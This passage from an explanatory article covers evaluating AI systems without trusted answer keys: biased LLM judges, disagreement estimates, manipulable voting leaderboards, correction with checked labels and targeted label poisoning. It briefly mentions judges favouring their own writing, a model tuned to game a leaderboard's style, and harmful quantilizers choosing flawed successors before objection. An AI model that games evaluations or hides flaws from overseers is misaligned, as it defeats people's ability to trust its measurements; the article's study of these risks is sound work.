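Most developers care less about a system's exact score than about whether a new version beats the old one. Schultzberg shows that a judge's errors roughly cancel out in such a comparison if the judge is equally accurate on both versions. If it isn't, the comparison can favor the worse version.

Suppose the old version gives a good output on 63% of tasks and the new one on 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good outputs and 5% of its bad ones. The last column shows what happens if it recognises slightly fewer of the new version's good outputs, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar:

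| | Old version | New version, same judge accuracy | New version, lower judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Good outputs that the judge passes | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Bad outputs that the judge passes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall pass rate | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |

With equal accuracy, the true gain of 2 points shows up as 1.7 points. With the lower accuracy, it shows up as a loss of 0.25 points. Schultzberg's general formula for the measured gain is

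$$\lambda\tau + \eta_e\,p_1 - \eta_p(1-p_1),$$

where *τ* is the true gain and *p*₁ is the new version's share of good outputs. *λ* is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, both measured on the old version. *η*ₑ and *η*ₚ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity when the judge turns to the new version. The first term only rescales the gain, but the other two can push the result in either direction.

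In this example, a 2.6-point drop in sensitivity is enough to hide the improvement completely. Running more tasks doesn't help, because it reduces chance variation but not the bias. With about 300,000 tasks per version, the false loss would become statistically significant.

The usual check on a judge would probably miss this error, because the judge in the table gives the correct verdict on about 92% of the old version's outputs and 90% of the new version's, both of which look respectable. The error can also favour the new version. Language models sometimes rate their own writing more highly, and if the judge passed 10% of the new version's bad outputs instead of 5%, a new version that was no better than the old one would appear almost two points better.

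Agreement across a wide range of changes can also mislead. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of product change, where the judge's scores are unrelated to the effect on users within each kind. Across both kinds together, the squared correlation between scores and effects is 0.81, because one kind has both a higher average score and a higher average effect. The scores can distinguish the two kinds, but they don't help a team choose between two changes of the same kind.

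### Using disagreement to estimate error

If two models give different answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) uses this to estimate a neural network's error rate without labels. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train such networks.) The developer trains the same network twice on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. The estimated error rate is the share of new items on which the two networks disagree.

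In effect, each network acts as the other's answer key. For yes/no questions, if the networks have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and are wrong together on a share *w* of items, their disagreement is

$$e_1 + e_2 - 2w.$$

The rate at which two networks disagree can be a poor estimate of their error rate. For example, two networks may each be wrong on 10% of items. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree and the estimate is zero. If they never err on the same item, they disagree on 20% of items, twice the true error rate. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18%. The estimate is exactly right only if half of each network's errors are shared, and there is no obvious reason why that should happen.

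Yet the estimates were often close. Jiang and Baek (2022), who helped develop the method, report that it worked for several network designs on common image recognition benchmarks. They also trained networks on one kind of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on another, such as sketches. Disagreement tracked error for many of these pairings, but not all.

The explanation involves calibration. Imagine training the network a great many times and asking every copy about each item. The group is calibrated if, among items where 80% of the copies say "yes", the truth is "yes" 80% of the time. Two copies picked at random disagree on such items with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A random copy is wrong 20% of the time when the truth is "yes" and 80% of the time when it is "no", so its error rate is

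$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%.$$

The two are equal, and the same holds for any other split of the copies. The theorem concerns averages over many copies, so it doesn't explain why a single pair was usually enough in the experiments. Jiang and Baek call that an open problem. The theorem also doesn't mean that disagreement can identify which items the networks get wrong.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a developer most needs a good estimate. Suppose the truth is "yes" on only 60% of the items where 80% of the copies say "yes". The copies still disagree on 32% of these items, but their error rate is now 44%. To check whether the copies are calibrated on new data, the developer needs correct answers for that data, which the method was meant to make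 unnecessary.

Using disagreement between networks to estimate their error is reasonable when the new data closely resembles data on which the developer has already checked calibration. On unfamiliar data, low disagreement may only mean that the networks learned the same mistakes.

### Leaderboards built on votes

Public leaderboards often replace the answer key with the preferences of ordinary users. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard then looks for ratings *R* that best explain all the votes, using a formula that resembles the one for chess ratings:

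$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A 100-point lead in the ratings means winning 64% of the votes. With millions of votes, the ratings can be very reliable. They are also a valid measure of which answers visitors like. They are a proxy for which model is more often correct, since visitors may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

Selective reporting can distort a performance proxy. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each one's rating by about 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually remove this advantage, but Singh and colleagues also found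 that large companies received far more of the voting data, which they could use to train models to suit the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operator disputed parts of the analysis.

The Llama 4 release also showed how much style can matter. In April 2025, Meta advertised that an experimental version of one model, which wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis, ranked second on the leaderboard. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operator has since begun adjusting ratings by default for features such as length and formatting. This helps when voters reward length for its own sake, but it can also remove credit that longer answers deserve for being more thorough.

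Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names to prevent cheating, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model wrote an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were then enough to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of votes on matchups between other models could also improve a model's rank, because the rating formula connects all the ratings.

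In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Jenny Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that most affected the rankings. Removing two of about 57,000 votes changed which model came first. This could happen only because the top two models were almost tied. The other votes are still useful, but a reader shouldn't treat first and second place as evidence that one model is better.

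### Hidden labels in label-free methods

Published results for label-free methods can overstate how well the methods will work for users, because researchers have correct answers that users won't have. Most methods have settings, such as how long to train. Suppose a method's accuracy ranges from 60% to 85% depending on its settings. A researcher can try them all on a small labelled set, pick the best and report 85%. That figure may be accurate, but a user with no labels can't tell which settings will achieve it.

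Weakly supervised learning trains models on cheap, noisy labels, such as those from Snorkel's rules. Researchers had proposed many elaborate methods for coping with the noise, and had used correctly labelled examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Dawei Zhu and colleagues showed in *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) how much those examples had mattered. Training directly on them removed most of the elaborate methods' advantage, even with only five correct examples per category.

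The finding is about the comparison and doesn't prove that noisy labels are useless. *Stronger Than You Think* (2024), a later benchmark by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, uses harder tasks with more categories and more carefully written rules. On many of these tasks, ordinary training needed more than 1,000 correct labels to match weak supervision. Correct labels had looked so effective in the earlier benchmarks partly because the tasks were easy.

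The same problem affects newer methods for finding what a language model treats as true. Canavan and colleagues disclosed that they used correct answers to set up their probes, so readers can take that into account. In other papers, the only sign that correct answers were used may be a mention of a "validation set".

### When expert opinion is the key

For some tasks, expert opinion is the best available answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, working alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

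At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. After analysing the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal and 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work. To get a clearer answer key, they kept only pairs where one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores match the answer key 77% of the time.

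The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41%.

These scores could mean that the models judge research badly or that the key is poor, but chance explains some of the results. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%, as Fable 5 did. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same small set of pairs.

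Random errors in the key can explain only part of a low score. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and everyone's errors are independent. By the formula for two advisers in the second section, 77% agreement means the key is right at least 77% of the time. Even at that lower limit, a score of 60% would mean Fable 5 was right on only about 69% of pairs. Random errors also pull scores towards 50%, so a model that beats chance would score below 50% only by luck.

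But the key's errors may not be random. The ten researchers came from two organisations and may share opinions about which kinds of work are valuable. If those opinions are wrong, a model with better judgement would lose points, like the perfect model marked against a majority vote. The researchers also had little time, spending 90 minutes on 15 proposals and then 60 minutes discussing them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

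Some of the models' failures don't depend on the key. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which no view about research justifies. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. So part of the low score comes from a specific flaw that a developer could correct without settling which proposals are best.

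Other benchmarks don't ask for opinions, but they measure something different. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models anticipate the problems and methods that researchers go on to choose. It warns that a close match doesn't imply better research, since a community can overlook a good idea. In a blinded comparison, though, experts thought non-matching AI proposals were less feasible than non-matching human papers, so the models' choices probably differed from the researchers' in more than taste.

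*TasteVal* (2026) scores models by the results of experiments. The baseline for each task is the best attempt from at least two human specialists, who had the same computing budget and time limit as the models and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A model can therefore beat the specialists, whereas on TASTE it can only agree with human judgments. But running experiments and judging proposals are different tasks, so beating the specialists on TasteVal wouldn't show that the researchers behind TASTE were wrong.

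## How much checked truth does a proxy need?

A developer who can check some answers can combine a few reliable judgements with many less reliable ones. The developer uses the checked answers to estimate how wrong the less reliable judgements are on average, then removes that error from the rest. This works even with a poor judge, but a poor judge only slightly reduces the number of checks needed.

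### Correcting a judge with a few checks

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and half of them are right, though the developer doesn't know this. An LLM judge passes 95% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, so it passes 60% overall. With so many answers, the 95% margin of error on that figure is only about one percentage point, but as an estimate of the chatbot's accuracy it is ten points too high.

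The developer then checks 200 more answers, picked at random. Of these, 104 (52%) happen to be right, and the judge passes 124 (62%). The judge's pass rate is ten points too high on these answers, so the developer lowers the 60% estimate to 50%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. For an average score, the estimate is

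$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr),$$

where *f* is the judge's score, *y* is the truth, *N* is the number of unchecked items and *n* is the number of checked ones. If the judge is too generous by some amount on average, the first term is expected to be too high by that amount and the second term to be negative by the same amount. The two cancel, so the method needs no assumption about how good the judge is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

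The 200 checks alone would give a margin of error of about 6.9 points, while the corrected estimate has one of about 5.3. The margin shrinks because the judge's errors vary less from answer to answer than correctness does. The correction also partly adjusts for chance in which answers were checked. The judge passed a higher share of the 200 checked answers than of answers overall, which showed that the checked answers were slightly better than average.

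The checked items must be a random sample of the items the developer cares about, or the developer must know how they differ from such a sample. The judge must also be independent of the checks, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method's validity depends on this independence. A developer who tuned the judge's instructions on those same 200 answers would underestimate its errors.

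According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems skip the correction and either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as combining the judge's answers to several prompts.

### What each check is worth

If the judge's scores are nearly random, the full correction adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

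$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,\bigl(\bar f_{\text{unchecked}} - \bar f_{\text{checked}}\bigr).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier formula. With unlimited judge scores, the developer knows the judge's overall average exactly, so only the checked items contribute chance error. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\operatorname{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(y,f) + \lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(f)\bigr).$$

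This is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*y*, *f*)/Var(*f*), where it equals Var(*y*)(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*, with *ρ* the correlation between the judge's scores and the truth. Without a judge the variance would be Var(*y*)/*n*, so each check does the work of 1/(1 − *ρ*²) checks:

| Correlation between judge and truth | Each check is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 checks |
| 0.7 | 2.0 checks |
| 0.9 | 5.3 checks |
| 0.99 | 50 checks |

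The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.71 with the truth. Even if it scored a billion answers, the 200 checks would only be as informative as about 410 checks without the judge.

### When the model is better than its judge

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this limit is serious for the strongest models. When scores are right-or-wrong and the checked items are chosen at random, no unbiased method of combining the judge's scores with the true ones beats the weighted correction above. If the judge also agrees with the truth on at least half of the items, but no more often than the model being tested succeeds, then *ρ*² is at most one half, so the judge can't reduce the number of checks by more than half.

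If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the truth 95% of the time but provides no information. Another judge with the same agreement rate might catch every wrong answer, but it would also fail an equal number of right ones, so only half the answers it failed would be wrong. This is about as useful as a judge with 95% agreement can be for this model, and it makes each check worth 1.9 checks made without the judge.

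If experts would have to label 1,000 answers to measure a new model precisely enough, judges that are no better than the model can reduce that number to 500 at best. Without further information, even a judge that agrees with experts on 95% of answers could put a model's score five points too high or too low. Two models might therefore have to differ by more than ten points before the judge's uncorrected scores were certain to rank them correctly.

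Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions. On MMLU, using a judge more than doubled the value of each check only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the value never doubled. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped a little. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled the value of each check when judging a model about five points less accurate than itself, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5.

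The theorem allows larger savings when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, a more general version raises the limit on savings from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. A developer might get such a judge for a task where a program can test the answer. The limit also applies to crowd workers, who are no better than an LLM judge if they are wrong as often as the model they assess.

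### Combining dependent sources

Checked labels can also replace the assumption that sources err independently. In *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees*, Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues (2021) estimate each source's error rate from a few correct labels and measure how often each pair of sources disagrees on unlabelled items. They then calculate the highest error rate a majority vote could have, given those numbers.

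For yes/no questions, if two sources have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and disagree on a share *d* of items, they are wrong together on (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *d*)/2. With three sources, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, so its error rate is

$$w_{12} + w_{13} + w_{23} - 2w_{123},$$

where each *w* is the share of items on which those sources are all wrong. The user can calculate the first three terms, but not the last. In the worst case it is as small as the other numbers allow.

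For the three advisers in the running example, the pairs are wrong together on 2%, 4% and 8% of items. The majority is therefore wrong on at most 14% of items, so its accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 86%. Its actual accuracy is 87.6%. When the 80% and 60% advisers read the same newsletter, the guaranteed minimum falls to 81.5%, and the actual accuracy is 84%. The method based on covariance alone predicted 97% accuracy for its weighted vote, which was actually right 80% of the time.

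In both cases the user would do better to follow the 90% adviser alone, and the method reaches the same result because it compares every odd-sized group of sources, including groups of one. Mazzetto and colleagues prove that if the user knows only the error rates, no rule can guarantee better results than the best single source. Knowing the disagreement rates as well makes a better guarantee possible. If three sources are each right 80% of the time and each pair disagrees on 32% of items, their majority is right at least 88% of the time, whether or not their errors are independent.

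These calculations treat the error rates as known, but an error rate of 20% estimated from 100 checks has a standard error of four points, so a careful user would allow for a range. The method was tested on 45 image classification tasks. On those where the sources were inaccurate, it was on average 15 points more accurate than a version of Dawid–Skene that also used the labels.

### Training on untrusted datasets

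A similar approach works for choosing training data. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, consider someone with a small trusted dataset and several larger ones from outsiders, such as laboratories that label medical scans. They measure each outside dataset by its discrepancy, which is the largest gap between any predictor's error rate on that dataset and its error rate on the trusted one:

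$$d_i = \max_h \bigl|\text{error of } h \text{ on dataset } i - \text{error of } h \text{ on trusted data}\bigr|.$$

Suppose some predictor is wrong on 10% of the trusted scans. If a laboratory has reversed all its labels, the same predictor will be wrong on about 90% of its scans, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8. If the labels are random, it is at least 0.4. The learner then chooses weights *α*, which add up to 1, to minimize

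$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}},$$

where *m* is the number of examples in each dataset. The first term favours datasets that resemble the trusted one, and the second favours using a lot of data. A very large *λ* means trusting everybody, while a *λ* close to zero puts all the weight on the closest dataset, which is the trusted one if the learner includes it.

This method makes no assumption about how many datasets are corrupt, unlike methods that need an honest majority. It did better than training on all the data or on the trusted data alone, for every kind and amount of corruption that Konstantinov and Lampert tested. It offers less protection against a small, targeted attack. If an attacker changes 1% of the labels in an otherwise good dataset, the discrepancy is at most 0.01 and the dataset keeps nearly all its weight. The average harm is small, but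 all of it may fall on the cases the attacker cares about.

### Where to place the checks

Random checks can measure how accurate a system is, but most of them are unnecessary if the only question is whether a new version is better than the old one. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that when two versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item can't contribute to the difference in accuracy.

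Suppose the two versions disagree on 4% of items. Their accuracies then differ by at most four points, so a developer who would accept a five-point drop doesn't need any checks. A developer who wants more precision can check 100 of the disagreements. If the new version is right on 45 of these, the old one on 35 and neither on 20, the new version is more accurate by 4% × 10/100, or 0.4 points. If the developer checked items at random instead, it would take about 2,500 checks to find 100 disagreements.

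Balachandran tested a procedure of this kind on 785 pairs of models. It approved 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. Updates that did need labels required a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random checks. The theory covers tasks such as classification, but not open-ended text scored by a judge.

Checking only the items on which the two versions differ saves checks, but it misses any errors they share on the other 96% of items. In Kohli's study of nine LLM judges, checking a sentence pair on which at least one judge dissented was four times as likely to find an error as checking a unanimous pair. But checking only disputed pairs would have missed the 29 errors on which the judges were unanimous.

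| Where the user checks | Errors the checks can find | What they can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | All kinds, as often as they occur | Rare errors, unless there are many checks |
| Items where sources disagree | Errors that some sources make and others don't | Errors that all sources share |
| Items where all sources agree | Errors that all sources share | Which source is better |

A user can check some items from each group and weight the results by group size. For Kohli's judges, the best allocation puts about a fifth of the checks on unanimous pairs, but it needs only about 12% fewer checks than random sampling. The main reason to check unanimous answers separately is to find out how far to trust them. If 300 such checks turn up no errors, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unanimous answers are wrong.

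Random checks also have the advantage that a source can't predict them, which is why they can motivate students to grade carefully.

### When the reference set is wrong too

All these methods assume that the checkers' labels are correct. In the chatbot example, suppose the people checking the answers miss some of the same mistakes as the judge. Wrong answers that pass the judge make up 12.5% of all answers, and the checkers accept most of them, amounting to 10% of all answers. They then label 60% of answers as right, the same share that the judge passes, so the correction is zero. The judge also appears to be right on 95% of the answers, when its true figure is 85%. More checks by the same people would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

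Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, asks whether a user can measure this kind of contamination. The proposed method needs at least two judges and two reference sets, with scores on a continuous scale. In the model, each judge's score is the true quality *t* plus an error *c* that all the judges share, plus noise of its own. Each reference score is *t* plus some fraction *b* of the judges' shared error, plus separate noise. The covariances are then

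$$K = \operatorname{Var}(t) + \operatorname{Var}(c), \quad M_k = \operatorname{Var}(t) + b_k\operatorname{Var}(c), \quad P = \operatorname{Var}(t) + b_1b_2\operatorname{Var}(c),$$

where *K* is between two judges, *M* is between the judges and a reference set, and *P* is between the two reference sets. Solving for the variance of true quality gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(t) = \frac{KP - M_1M_2}{K + P - M_1 - M_2}.$$

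For example, if *K* is 2, *M*₁ is 1.2, *M*₂ is 1.5 and *P* is 1.1, the formula gives 0.4/0.4 = 1. The judges' shared error then also has a variance of 1. The first reference set contains 20% of that error and the second contains 50%.

This method can measure quality without any clean data only if its model is right. If everybody, including the people who built the reference sets, prefers long answers, the formula counts that preference as quality. If all the judges use the same instructions and make additional errors because of them, a contaminated reference set can look clean. Sunkavalli has tests for some of these violations, but none can detect an error common to the whole panel. Both real panels in the study, one of human raters and one of LLMs from six providers, failed a preliminary test of the model's assumptions, so nobody has yet validly applied the estimator to real judges. If all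 the scores are on a scale such as 1 to 5, the contamination isn't identifiable, however many reference sets there are.

### When no feedback can be fully trusted

Some questions may have no reference set that anyone should treat as final. One example is how people want an AI system to behave. People give wrong instructions, approve of things they later regret and disagree with one another. In *Learning Normativity* (AI Alignment Forum, 2020), Abram Demski asks how a system could learn correct behaviour under these conditions.

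Demski's main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from people who make mistakes, and no list of grammatical rules covers every case. Usage, rules and corrections are all evidence of what is correct, but none of them defines it. Demski lists nine things that a system should allow for in order to learn in this way:

- No perfect feedback: any piece of feedback may be wrong.
- Uncertain feedback: people can say how sure they are.
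- Reinterpretable feedback: the system can change its mind about what feedback meant, or learn that somebody's feedback is worse just before lunch.
- No perfect loss function: the system never treats the formula it is trained to minimize as exactly what people want.
- Learning at all levels: it learns what people value, how to learn what they value, and so on upwards.
- Sharing between levels: lessons from one level carry over to others, since people can give feedback on only a few.
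- Feedback on the process: people can object to how the system reached an answer, as well as to the answer.
- Feedback on the whole process: no part of the system is exempt, including the part that handles objections.
- Generalization: after an objection to one way of thinking, the system also avoids similar ones.

As a first attempt, Demski proposes recursive quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% of a set of options thought to be safe, since the highest-scoring option may have come first because of an error in the scoring. It needs a scoring rule, a safe set and a percentage. Demski has other quantilizers choose these, and further quantilizers choose theirs, until another round no longer changes the result.

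Demski acknowledges two serious problems. The proposal fails the third requirement because the system's way of interpreting feedback is fixed. Harmful initial quantilizers could also pick harmless-looking successors with hidden flaws, then disappear before anyone could object to them. Another problem is that stopping when nothing changes means stopping when the quantilizers approve of one another, which a group with bad values could also do. Demski expects many "crazy" stable outcomes, so what the system learns depends heavily on where it starts.

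In a review on the forum, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021) object that language has no single standard of correct use, since journalism and fiction follow different norms. They also doubt that the regress of learning how to learn can be stopped satisfactorily. A system that examines itself would depend on its initial assumptions, and two such systems might reach different conclusions. A commenter on the original post suggested assuming from the start that feedback is somebody's attempt to communicate. Demski replied that this would build in one model of communication that the system might never get beyond, and the commenter largely agreed.

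The review also notes that the original post doesn't argue that its requirements are essential for safety. Demski makes more of a case in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), partly on the grounds that people should be able to correct their mistakes wherever they made them. When a commenter suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and sometimes modifies itself, Demski replied that the difficulty is circularity, because how much the system trusts an idea may depend on how much it already trusts that idea.

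In *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), Joel Saarinen goes further than Demski and doubts that there is one fixed set of human values to learn. The post compares recursive quantilizers with two ideas from philosophy. One of them, from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, treats some decisions as conventions. If Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, neither can measure the other's pleasure on a common scale, but they can adjust their estimates until they agree on who gets it. Saarinen points out that people can also agree to do something harmful, such as robbing a bank.

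Richard Pettigrew proposes averaging the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. In Saarinen's example, someone is deciding how much income to save for retirement. The future self rates saving 15% at 10, the present self at 6 and the past self at 3. In the same order, they rate saving 10% at 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, saving 10% wins by 6.7 to 6.3. If the future self counts for half and the others for a quarter each, saving 15% wins by 7.25 to 6. The result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing them but no firm rule.

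Saarinen finds Demski's proposal the most promising of the three because it is meant to improve values over time while leaving them open to revision, but expects it to be hard to build. Improvement is also hard to judge. Petersen (2020) observes in *Machines learning values* that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. *Learning values, or defining them?* suggests giving up the search for a hidden true answer and asking whether a learning procedure is a good definition of human values. On that view, people can still find reasons to reject a procedure, but they can't measure its error rate, because there is no separate truth to compare it with.
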